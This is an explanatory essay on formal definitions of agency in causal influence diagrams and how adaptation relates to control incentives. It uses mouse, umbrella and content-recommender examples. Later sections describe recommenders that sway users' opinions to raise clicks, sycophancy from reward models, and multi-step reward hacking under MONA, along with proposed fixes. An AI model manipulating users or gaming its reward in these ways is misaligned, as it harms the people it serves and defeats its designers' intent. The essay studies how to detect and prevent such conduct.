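An experimenter who tried only sand could miss an arrow. Sand raises p to 0.95, which improves the mouse's chances but doesn't change its best policy, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt to the ice. Varying p while holding q at one half would lead to the same mistake, because every policy is then equally good. Algorithm 1 therefore has to try many settings.

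That could take a lot of computation. When a commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post asked how much, Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, though he hadn't looked at it in detail. The number of pairs grows at that rate. As written, the procedure may also have to try every combination of settings of the other variables for each pair, which is 256 combinations when there are ten two-valued variables. Kenton suggested merging variables when the computation is too large. He expected that this would rarely hide agency entirely, but it could change the number of agents and the labels. Everitt replied that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", since he sees the work's main value as clarifying how concepts such as influence, incentive and agency relate. That seems right for now, and the algorithm is most useful as a precise statement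 of what one would have to observe.

### From mechanisms to decisions and back

Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges, directly or through other variables, get the same colour and belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable, as in the original diagram. The ordinary clockwork toy has no terminal edges, so Algorithm 2 labels all three variables as chance.

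The labels depend on which variables are in the graph, partly because leaving one out changes what the remaining mechanisms represent. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The thermometer's mechanism is just how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't depend on the scale. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism becomes whatever determines which thermometer gets made. This does depend on the scale, so the thermometer is now labelled as the decision. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer.

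Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting a game graph to a mechanised one, and requires no experiments. It uses Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's test of whether a variable matters to a decision rule. The test adds an extra parent to the variable and checks whether this parent is d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything the agent observes. If it is, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable's mechanism to the decision's mechanism. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path leads from the decision to it without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

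The result is easy to check for the original mouse, where both X̃ and Ũ have arrows into D̃. When the mouse can see the cheese, the cheese's usual location has no arrow into the policy, because the extra parent of the cheese's location is blocked by the mouse's observation of where the cheese is. "Go towards the cheese" remains the best policy however often the cheese is on the left. The mouse would only need a new policy if something else changed, such as the ice.

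This answer requires the mouse to have a sensible plan for everything it might see, including things that never happen. Hammond and colleagues show that the arrows can change under a weaker standard, where the agent only has to do well on average. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always went right would do as well on average as one that went towards the cheese, so the set of optimal policies would depend on the cheese's usual location.

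Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back returns the original only if every mechanism with incoming arrows from other mechanisms has at least one such arrow that is terminal. This condition is needed because a mechanised graph can show one chance variable's mechanism responding to another's, which a game graph cannot represent.

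### What Theorem 1 assumes

Theorem 1 states that if a real system satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its correct game graph. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. After any set of changes to the mechanisms, every agent plays optimally in every situation it could face.
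3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first as the restrictive one because it fails in cases such as two agents that share a utility. They call the others "more benign", but the next three are demanding too.

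To show that Algorithm 2 finds every real decision, Kenton and colleagues choose a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities and make every variable on it copy the one before. The agent then chooses 1 to get a utility of 1. If the experimenter inverts the last step, so that 1 produces 0, the agent switches to 0, which reveals an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies become equally good and the agent has no reason to switch, so the arrow is terminal. A similar argument shows that a variable that isn't a utility can't pass the utility test, because once it has no effects, its mechanism can't change anyone's expected utility.

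Optimal play after every intervention is a strong assumption for a mouse or a trained system. A mouse that changes direction only when the gain is large would still be identified as an agent, because a single response is enough to draw an arrow. But responses that optimal play would rule out can cause errors. Suppose the mouse habitually reverses direction when the floor makes it slip most of the time, even when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from X̃ would then pass the utility test, and Algorithm 2 would wrongly identify the mouse's position as something it values for its own sake.

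The assumption about ties looks like a technicality, but the two tests work precisely by creating ties. In the table, every row in which something is cut off ends in one. An animal that tends to repeat whatever it was doing before a reward might settle into a firmer habit when cheese is common than when it is rare, even though its choices have no effect on the cheese. Its policy would then respond to q with its direction cut off from its position, so the arrow from Ũ would fail the decision test. The mouse would cease to be an agent because of a superstition. (Choosing by a fair coin flip in every tie would break the letter of the assumption but do no harm, since Algorithm 1 compares distributions.)

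The fourth assumption, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, comes closest to begging the question. Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision when its mechanism has such an edge, and the proof that it labels only decisions just cites the assumption. So the theorem doesn't establish that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. Someone who thinks some non-agents adapt in the same way disagrees with the definition, and the theorem can't settle that disagreement.

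Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 finds a given decision but may wrongly label other variables as decisions. The graph must contain the decision's utility or a variable between the decision and that utility, and the variable it contains must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. It must be possible to make changes that would alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. These conditions are more realistic for experiments, especially in a software simulation, where the environment is easy to change.

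In 2022, Kenton and colleagues claimed to have an algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data". They were more careful in the abstract of the 2023 version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024). There they claimed an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The definition is the same in both abstracts. With the added words, they concede part of Carey's objection, since somebody has to supply the variables before the algorithm can start.

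### Rival definitions

*Agents and Devices* also starts from Dennett but requires no intervention. Orseau and colleagues describe an agent by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, given its behaviour. They demonstrate this on the paths of an object in a small grid world.

Besides the objection that very simple behaviour can't be compressed, Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock, as an agent. The rock may not be the best example, because "stays where it is" is shorter than any account of what the rock is trying to achieve, so a method that favours short descriptions would probably classify it as a device. The objection is stronger for the mouse and the clockwork toy, since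 any method based only on their behaviour on the same ice must classify both the same way.

Orseau and colleagues' method has the advantage of working on systems that one can only observe, whereas Algorithm 1 requires control over every mechanism. It also gives a probability, which allows for doubt about borderline cases, while Algorithm 1 gives a yes-or-no answer for every arrow.

Another rival is Alex Flint's notion of an optimizing system (2020), which Kenton and colleagues quote as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The mouse, the ice and the cheese together fit this description, since the mouse usually ends up eating the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call the proposal insightful but object that it doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests using a further property, redirectability,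 to help separate them. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this property can pick out the decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes where the system ends up. For example, turning the mouse around, changing the ice or moving the cheese can each redirect the outcome. The causal definition does distinguish these, because only the mouse's policy responds to changes in the other two mechanisms. However, Flint's notion applies to a system as a whole, so one can use it before dividing the system into decisions and outcomes, a step that Carey thought had no objectively right answer.

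Other definitions differ mainly in how much they require. Richard Ngo (2020) describes goal-directed systems as having self-awareness, planning, coherence and several other properties. Kenton and colleagues consider this a much stronger kind of agency than theirs, and the mouse needs none of these properties to pass their tests. Decision theory and economics define an agent as something that selects a policy to optimize an objective. Kenton and colleagues' definition is consistent with this, but can be applied without knowing in advance who is deciding or what they want.

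*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead tests whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as the beliefs of an agent solving a POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The problem doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, and even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world. How the machine came to exist is irrelevant to this test, whereas on the causal definition a thermostat or a fully trained policy may or may not count as an agent, depending on whether one includes the process that created it.

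## How are having an incentive and being an agent related?

Kenton and colleagues present their agent test as a step before incentive analysis. An experimenter first finds out which variables are decisions and utilities, then works out the agent's incentives from the resulting game graph. Kenton and colleagues say the test gives "an extra layer of assurance" that the graph contains no modelling mistake. They also say their definition of an agent "fits nicely" with the work on incentives, because both rely on how a system would behave in counterfactual situations.

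The two tests use different counterfactuals, though. The test for a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive holds an optimal policy fixed and changes something else, while the test for an agent changes a mechanism and lets the system choose a new policy. It isn't obvious that they have to agree.

Most of the relation between having an incentive and being an agent follows from the two papers' definitions, though neither paper states it as a theorem. In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive requires adaptation, but adaptation guarantees a control incentive only on variables that the decision can affect. A response incentive can exist with or without adaptation.

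### s-reachability and Lemma 3

**S-reachability**, which Algorithm 3 checks with Koller and Milch's test, links the two tests. A variable V is s-reachable from a decision D if an extra parent V̂ added to V would be d-connected to at least one of the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes at D.

V̂ represents V's mechanism. The agent already knows its observations when it compares its actions, so V's mechanism is worth considering only if it could provide further information about the utilities the agent's action can affect.

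Koller and Milch designed the test for games, to find which other decision rules one has to know before optimizing a given one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates the underlying idea for structural causal influence models. One decision relies on another if changing only the second decision's rule can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), by Hammond, Everitt and others, extends the test to chance and utility variables. It interprets the test as a check on whether knowing a variable's distribution could have value of information.

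Lemma 3 of *Discovering Agents* connects this test to experiments. Under the five assumptions of Theorem 1, Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃ exactly when V is s-reachable from D. Kenton and colleagues prove the two directions separately:

- If V is not s-reachable, changing its mechanism makes no difference to the distribution of the relevant utilities, given the action and the observations. The agent faces the same optimization problem as before. Since it plays optimally in every situation and breaks ties in a fixed order, it chooses the same decision rule, and the algorithm draws no arrow.
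- If V is s-reachable, Koller and Milch show how to build a model with the same graph in which changing V's mechanism changes the best decision rule. The experimenter can turn the real system into that model, because the fifth assumption allows any variable to depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The algorithm then draws the arrow.

The arrow therefore means that the policy changes under some setting of the other mechanisms, possibly one far from the actual setting. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) similarly explains that s-reachability is complete in the sense that, if a variable passes the test, some choice of probabilities and policies makes its mechanism relevant.

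The claim that a graph admits an incentive has the same form, since it means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Changing the mechanisms turns one model into another with the same graph. Both claims are therefore about the same family of models, so we can compare them using only the graph.

### From control incentives to adaptation

By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X when a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility U. In any such graph, X is also s-reachable from D:

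1. Add X̂ with an arrow into X. There is now a directed path from X̂ through X to U.
2. U is downstream of D, so it is one of the utilities that the test considers.
3. Every step of the path is a chain, so one can block it only by conditioning on X or on a variable between X and U.
4. The test conditions on D and the agent's observations. X and the variables after it are all downstream of D. If any of them were D itself or an observation, the arrows would form a cycle, which a causal influence diagram can't have.

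The path is therefore open, and by Lemma 3 there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. So whenever a graph admits a control incentive on X, the policy adapts to X's mechanism under some setting of the other mechanisms. For example, the mouse's diagram has the path D → X → U, and the mouse adapts to the ice. It follows that if a policy doesn't adapt to X's mechanism under any setting of the other mechanisms, the system has no control incentive on X.

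For utilities, the condition for a terminal edge is the same as the condition for a control incentive. The second part of Lemma 3 confirms that experiments find a terminal edge from a utility's mechanism exactly where Algorithm 3 would draw one. Nothing lies downstream of a utility in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, so such an edge requires only a directed path from D to U, which is also their criterion for a control incentive on U. Under these assumptions, a system with one decision is an agent exactly when its graph admits an incentive to control something it values.

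### Adaptation without a control incentive

The converse fails for other variables. Suppose a person decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it reduces their utility by 0.3, getting wet reduces their utility by 1, and it rains with probability r. The person gets wet if it rains and they have no umbrella. In the diagram, arrows run from rain (R) and the decision (D) to getting wet (W), and from D and W to utility (U).

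Suppose first that the person can't tell in the morning whether it will rain. Carrying the umbrella gives an expected utility of −0.3 and leaving it gives −r, so the best policy switches at r = 0.3. Someone who moves from a town where r = 0.1 to one where r = 0.6 should start carrying an umbrella every day. The policy adapts to the mechanism of rain. This matches the graph, in which nothing blocks the path R̂ → R → W → U.

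Yet there is no control incentive on rain, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. There is no response incentive either, because the decision has no incoming arrows. Under a fixed policy, the person does the same thing on wet and dry days.

Rain does have value of information and value of control. At r = 0.5 the person's best expected utility is −0.3. If they knew whether it would rain, they would pay for the umbrella only on wet days and average −0.15, and if they could stop the rain they would get 0. Adaptation is more like these two quantities than like the incentives, because in all three the agent can choose a new policy after the change.

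Getting wet is different because the decision affects it. At r = 0.5, the optimal policy is to carry the umbrella, which gives a utility of −0.3. If the person carried it but got wet as often as they would have without it, their expected utility would be −0.8. So they have a control incentive on getting wet, and they also adapt to its mechanism. For example, they would leave the umbrella at home if it leaked so badly that it didn't keep them any drier.

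The converse fails only for variables that the decision can't affect. Suppose X is downstream of D and there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. By Lemma 3, some open path leads from X̂ to a utility, and it begins X̂ → X. If the next arrow also pointed into X, X would be a collider, and the path would be open only if we conditioned on X or something downstream of it. But the test conditions only on D and the observations, none of which are downstream of D. So the next arrow must point away from X. The same argument applies to each later variable until the path reaches the utility. This gives a directed path from D through X to a utility, which is the criterion for a control incentive.

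Putting the two directions together, a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when the policy adapts to X's mechanism and X is downstream of the decision. (This concerns direct arrows between mechanisms. If mechanisms depend on one another, a policy can also adapt indirectly.)

This fits Kenton and colleagues' suggestion to use adaptation to test whether a decision's influence on a variable is goal-directed or incidental. The mouse's choice determines where it leaves footprints, but the mouse wouldn't choose differently if the snow took footprints differently, so that influence is incidental. The test assumes that the decision does influence the variable. Without that assumption, one might conclude from the umbrella owner's adaptation that they were trying to change the weather.

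### Responding and adapting

Now suppose the person can see whether it is raining before they leave, so there is an arrow from R to D. On a wet day, the loss is 0.3 if they carry the umbrella and 1 if they leave it. On a dry day, the loss is 0.3 if they carry it and 0 if they leave it. The best policy is therefore to carry it only when it rains, whatever the value of r in their town.

When the person observes rain (R), the policy no longer adapts to the mechanism of rain (R̂), because R blocks every path out of R̂ in the graph. But there is a response incentive on rain, because if somebody made it rain on a dry morning, the person would take the umbrella instead of leaving it.

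A system responds to a variable if it changes its action when the variable changes, while following the same policy. It adapts if it changes the policy itself when the variable's mechanism changes. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, post-policy interventions reveal responses and pre-policy interventions reveal adaptations.

Changing policy and responding to an observation under the same policy can look similar from outside. After moving from the dry town to the wet one, the person who can't see the rain goes from never carrying an umbrella to always carrying one, and the person who can see it goes from carrying one on 10% of days to 60%. Both carry an umbrella more often, but only the first has changed policy. To tell the difference, an observer would have to record the weather as well as the umbrellas and check whether each person treats wet and dry days as they did before. The same difficulty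 arises with a language model whose behaviour varies with its context.

A policy can also do both. Suppose the person sees only a forecast, which is correct with probability a, and let r = 0.5. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 1 − a, so they should leave the umbrella behind only if 1 − a is below 0.3, that is, if a is above 0.7. The best policy is therefore to follow the forecast if a = 0.9, but to carry the umbrella every day if a falls to 0.6.

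With the better forecast, the person responds to the forecast and, through it, to the rain. They also adapt to the forecast's accuracy, even though they observe the forecast itself. This is because the forecast F is a collider on the path F̂ → F ← R → W → U, so observing it opens the path. They adapt to r too, since with a = 0.9 they should ignore a dry forecast once r is above about 0.79. But they have no control incentive on either variable.

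When the person can see the rain, the results hold only if r is strictly between 0 and 1. If it never rains, "never carry it" earns as much as "carry it when it rains". Everitt and colleagues count any policy with the highest expected utility as optimal, so "never carry it" would be an optimal policy that doesn't respond to rain, and the response incentive would disappear.

As with the mouse that could see the cheese, the lack of adaptation here depends on Lemma 3's stricter standard of optimal play. For agents that only have to do well on average, Hammond and colleagues also count a mechanism as relevant if it is d-connected to what the agent observes. Rain's mechanism meets this condition when the person can see the rain, so the arrow from R̃ to D̃ would come back.

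### The mouse on very slippery ice

The match between control incentives and adaptation holds for graphs but can fail in a particular model. Suppose the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5. In any single trial, choosing the other direction would still have put the mouse in the other square. But both choices have an expected utility of 0.5, so the mouse has no control incentive on its position, or even on getting the cheese.

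The mouse is still an agent when p is one half. Kenton and colleagues point out that both choices are optimal at that value, but Algorithm 1 also considers other values, at which the mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese. The mouse is an agent because of how it would behave across a range of floors, but whether it has an incentive depends on the floor it is on.

Controlling its position would now be worth more to the mouse. Choosing its square without slipping would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, compared with 0.2 on the original ice.

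A model can also have a control incentive even if an experimenter who changes only one mechanism would find no adaptation. Suppose the ice is as it was originally, but choosing left gives the mouse an electric shock that lowers its utility by 5. The mouse always goes right, and its expected utility is 0.7. If its position were what choosing left would have produced, but it got no shock, its expected utility would be 0.3. So there is a control incentive on position. But no change to the ice alone could make the mouse go left, because the cheese adds only 1 to its utility. To find the adaptation that Lemma 3 guarantees, the experimenter would also have to turn off the shock.

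In this model, position affects utility, but that effect doesn't determine what the mouse does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they compare their concept with the notion of intention proposed by Kleiman-Weiner and others in 2015. They consider that notion more refined because it includes only the variables that determine how an optimal policy behaves, but they say it lacks a proper formal definition.

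The table shows the results for the umbrella and the mouse, with r = 0.5 for the umbrella, a = 0.9 for the forecast and q = 0.9 for the mouse. The "Adapts" column gives the result of Algorithm 1, which considers every setting of the mechanisms. The incentive columns apply to the model with these particular values.

| Variable | Adapts to its mechanism | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
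|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, when the person can't see it | Yes | No | No |
| Rain, when the person can see it | No | Yes | No |
| Rain, when the person sees a forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Getting wet, when the person can't see the rain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mouse's position, p = 0.75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mouse's position, p = 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

### What the derivation assumes

The comparison covers only diagrams with a single decision, because Everitt and colleagues define their incentives for that case, although Lemma 3 allows for several decisions and agents. The derivation also assumes that the game graph's labels are correct, so it can't show that they are.

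The criteria for incentives concern graphs and optimal policies, and they would hold even if no real system played optimally, whereas claims about adaptation concern what a system would do in an experiment. A control incentive leads to adaptation only if the system learns about the change and finds the new best policy. For example, a mouse's decision problem could have a control incentive on the mouse's position, but the mouse would not adapt if it never noticed that the ice had changed.

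The converse assumes that the system doesn't change its policy for no reason. If the mouse changed direction whenever the snow took deeper footprints, the experimenter would find influence and adaptation and wrongly infer a control incentive on the footprints.

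## If a policy adapts, does the system have an incentive?

A system does not always have an incentive when its policy adapts. The match between adaptation and control incentives holds only for direct arrows between mechanisms, but a policy can also adapt to one mechanism through a second mechanism that depends on the first. Kenton and colleagues found such a case in a design that Everitt and colleagues had proposed to stop a content recommender from manipulating its users.

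### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues take the worry about manipulation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a recommender rewarded for clicks changes people so that their clicks become easier to predict. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

The diagram has a directed path from the posts, through the user's influenced opinions, to the clicks, which are the utility. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The system also observes a model of the user's original opinions.

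Carey and colleagues note that this incentive requires two causal links, one from the posts to the user's opinions and one from those opinions to the system's reward. Designers can do little about the first link, so the proposal is to cut the second. The redesigned system is rewarded for predicted clicks, which a separate model calculates from the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the graph admits no control incentive on them. It still admits one on predicted clicks, which is why Everitt and colleagues expect the system to keep delivering posts that the user likes.

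Both papers add the condition that the model must predict what the original user would click on, leaving out any change of opinion caused by earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each person only one post while collecting the training data, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

### A model fitted to past clicks

Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a model to data from past users instead. Earlier posts had changed some of those users' opinions. If people in general were easier to sway, the past clicks would be different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from there to the policy.

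An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A recommender shows each user two posts, either both neutral or both polarising, and earns a point if the user clicks on the second. Users click on a neutral post with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. They click on a polarising post with probability 0.4 if they are unswayed and 0.7 if they are swayed. The first polarising post sways a fraction s of users, which we can call their susceptibility, and neutral posts sway nobody. The polarising pair therefore earns

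0.4(1 − s) + 0.7s = 0.4 + 0.3s

on average, which is more than the neutral pair's 0.5 when s is above one third.

Suppose the company showed past users both kinds of pair at random and fitted a model to their clicks. The table compares this model with actual clicks, and with a model fitted to users who each saw a single post.

| What the system earns | Neutral pair | Polarising pair, s = 0.2 | Polarising pair, s = 0.6 |
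|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Clicks predicted from past pairs | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Clicks predicted from single posts | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, the best policy is to show neutral posts when s = 0.2 and polarising posts when s = 0.6, so both policies adapt to susceptibility. In the third row, neutral posts are always best.

At s = 0.6, the system in each of the first two rows shows polarising posts. To test for a control incentive, we give the user the opinions they would have had after two neutral posts, but leave the polarising posts in place. Actual clicks then fall from 0.58 to 0.4, so a system rewarded for actual clicks has a control incentive on opinions. The clicks predicted from past pairs stay at 0.58, because the prediction does not depend on this user's current opinions. A system rewarded for those predicted clicks therefore has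 no control incentive on opinions, although it shows the same posts and sways the same six users in ten.

The system's policy adapts to susceptibility only through the model. If an experimenter keeps the model fixed and lowers s to 0.2, the system keeps showing polarising posts. Algorithm 1 therefore draws no direct arrow from the opinions' mechanism to the policy, as expected when there is no control incentive. Algorithm 2 then returns the diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew, with the posts as the decision and predicted clicks as the utility. The labels are all correct, but the diagram doesn't show that the policy depends on how easily people are swayed.

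### Did the graph miss an incentive?

Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret the adaptation as goal-directed influence on the user, since the policy changes when the effect of the posts on people changes. On this reading, the graph leaves out something that matters for safety. They accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of user model in mind, but the diagram alone doesn't show which kind it is.

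The example gives this reading some support. Rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones doesn't protect anyone, because the two systems choose the same posts at every level of susceptibility. It also seems natural to say that the second system shows polarising posts because they sway people. It would show neutral posts if the polarising ones didn't sway anyone.

One could reply that the system steers people without having an incentive to, since its influence on this user's opinions doesn't affect its utility. This distinction has practical consequences. Suppose the app gains a notification sound that makes every user receptive to polarising posts, and the sound didn't exist when the company collected its data. A system rewarded for actual clicks could learn to use the sound and raise its clicks to 0.7. A system rewarded for the old model's predictions would gain nothing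 from the sound, and can steer people only in ways that worked on past users.

That protection lasts only until the company refits the model. If it refits the model every night, the sound's effect soon appears in the data, then in the predictions, and then in the policy. A simple program that learns from actual clicks works in much the same way. It keeps an average of the clicks each option has received and picks the option with the highest average, and that average is itself a prediction fitted to past clicks.

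So either diagram could describe the same software. If the modeller includes a variable for predicted clicks, that variable gets the utility label, and the graph admits no control incentive on opinions. If the modeller includes only actual clicks, the policy adapts directly to how those clicks depend on the posts, so actual clicks get the utility label and the graph does admit a control incentive on opinions.

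I therefore think the right reading depends on whether the company keeps refitting the model. If the model is frozen, the system lacks the incentive, although it may still sway people. If the company keeps refitting it to results, designers should analyse the system as though it were rewarded for those results. Refitting can also create an incentive that would appear even in the predicted-clicks diagram if the diagram covered several days. A system that tries to maximize total predicted clicks over many days can sway users today, which raises the click rates in tomorrow's data and so its later predictions.

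### When the graph can be trusted

Kenton and colleagues think the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, since two systems can have the same graph but call for different conclusions. They propose trusting the analysis only when no mechanisms other than those of decisions have incoming arrows, meaning that how each chance or utility variable works must not depend on how anything else in the diagram works. They consider this condition often reasonable. They also suggest that incentive analysis might be extended to dependent mechanisms, but leave this for future work.

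The condition looks harder to meet in machine learning, where developers often fit the utility function to data. *MONA* mentions that language models trained on human feedback can become sycophantic. Suppose developers fit a reward model to people's ratings and then train a language model on it. If the raters had liked flattery more, the reward model would have been different, and the language model would probably flatter more. The language model can't influence the ratings, because the raters have already given them. But the reward's mechanism depends on the mechanism for their ratings, which violates the condition.

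A designer can check for this by asking whether each function other than the policy would have been different if another part of the diagram had worked differently. A function that predicts clicks from past pairs would have been, because its predictions depend on how earlier posts changed people's opinions. One that predicts clicks from single posts would not, since nobody in the data had seen an earlier post.

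Carey and colleagues warned about proxies when they first proposed the predicted-clicks design in 2020, and their warning applies here too. In the example, predicted clicks are a proxy for swayed opinions. The polarising pair is predicted to get many clicks because it swayed past users, so an incentive to raise predicted clicks leads to the same choices as an incentive to sway people.

This warning covers more cases than Kenton and colleagues' condition, because proxies can exist even when all the mechanisms are independent. If unswayed users in the example clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the model fitted to single posts would favour polarising posts too. Its predictions would still not take swaying into account, and the graph would correctly show no incentive to control opinions. The system would sway people anyway, because the posts they like also sway them.

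*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the same possibility, in which the content that most interests a user would also radicalize them. It connects this to *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman critique the 2020 recommender design. Their critique concerns mutual information, which two variables have when knowing one helps to predict the other. If opinions have mutual information with the utility, a system may systematically influence those opinions without an incentive to do so.

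### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general way to remove a control incentive, and the design with predicted clicks is a special case of it. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part and a "delicate" part. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs may qualify, since there may be no acceptable way to rank them for a reward. The price of an asset is another example, since the law may forbid anyone from deliberately influencing it.

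The agent is then trained to maximize only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate state, Z. This takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Work out the values that Z would take under the default action, written Z(ā).
3. Score each possible action a by the reward it would produce if Z took the values Z(ā).

The third step uses a nested counterfactual, like the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The agent's choice can't change Z(ā), so no path leads from its action through the delicate state to its score. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, an agent trained on this score has no control incentive on Z. The designer must ensure that the estimate of Z(ā) doesn't depend on anything downstream of the action, or the incentive returns.

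Suppose the default in the invented example is the neutral pair. That pair sways nobody, so the polarising pair scores 0.4 regardless of susceptibility, and the system always shows neutral posts.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z(ā). The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a default policy that one trusts. A simpler way is to use a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, and the simplest is to hold it at its present value. A frozen model of the user's original opinions is an example of the last method. (A comment on *counterfactual control incentives* describes a similar construction for agents that take many actions. There, too, some of the arrows into the utilities come from a variable that represents the past.)

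Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in and earned 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, scored as though the person stays on the path, took the long route. When it was made to act at random one time in ten, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and then took the short route. So it responds to where the person is, but has no reason to move them.

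The choice of default policy can matter a lot. Farquhar and colleagues used a default that recommends articles at random in their second experiment, on content recommendation. In the invented example, a random default would show the polarising pair half the time and sway s/2 of the users. The polarising pair would then score 0.4 + 0.15s, which is more than 0.5 when s is above two thirds. The recommender would adapt to susceptibility and sway people, but it would have no control incentive on their opinions.

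This case resembles that of the umbrella owner, who adapts to the rain but can't affect it, except that the recommender's posts do change opinions. An experimenter using Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directed influence would find both influence and adaptation, and would wrongly conclude that the system was changing opinions in order to raise its score.

### What the repair leaves open

The experiment on content recommendation used a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z(ā) reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

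None of them stopped users' preferences from drifting. Preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. They changed faster when users saw the same topic often, as they do with an accurate recommender. So in this simulation, some of the influence on users is a side effect of accurate recommendations and would remain without the incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, that the delicate state be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is both stable and easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens if you press in the right places but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hold them despite many competing influences. But they regard stability as an empirical matter of degree, and say it seems hard to prove.

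The objective is also hard to estimate. When an action has effects over more than one time step, experiments generally can't identify the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions, and the problem of the fitted model can return. To score the polarising pair correctly, the designers in the example need to know that unswayed users click on polarising posts with probability 0.4. The records of past pairs contain only posts and clicks, and the estimate from them is 0.58. To find the correct probability, the designers would have to observe people's opinions, which Farquhar and colleagues admit can be hard. Kenton and colleagues include the path-specific paper among the applications of graphical analysis that their example calls into question.

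*MONA*, also by Farquhar et al., removes a different incentive and faces a similar problem. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward by behaving in ways its designers didn't want. Training considers only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer is not supposed to base this judgement on the action's observed consequences. In the experiments, multi-step reward hacking could return when approval did depend on outcomes, even though training still considered only immediate reward. Approval plays the same role here as predicted clicks do in the recommender. If it depends on observed outcomes, the outcomes that the designers tried to exclude can still shape the policy.

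*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on people's preferences, whether it is intentional or a by-product. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and limits both the size of this difference and how fast it grows. In the invented example at s = 0.6, the polarising pair sways 60% of users and the neutral pair sways none. If the neutral pair is the baseline, a limit of 10% would rule out the polarising pair, however much reward the system got for clicks.

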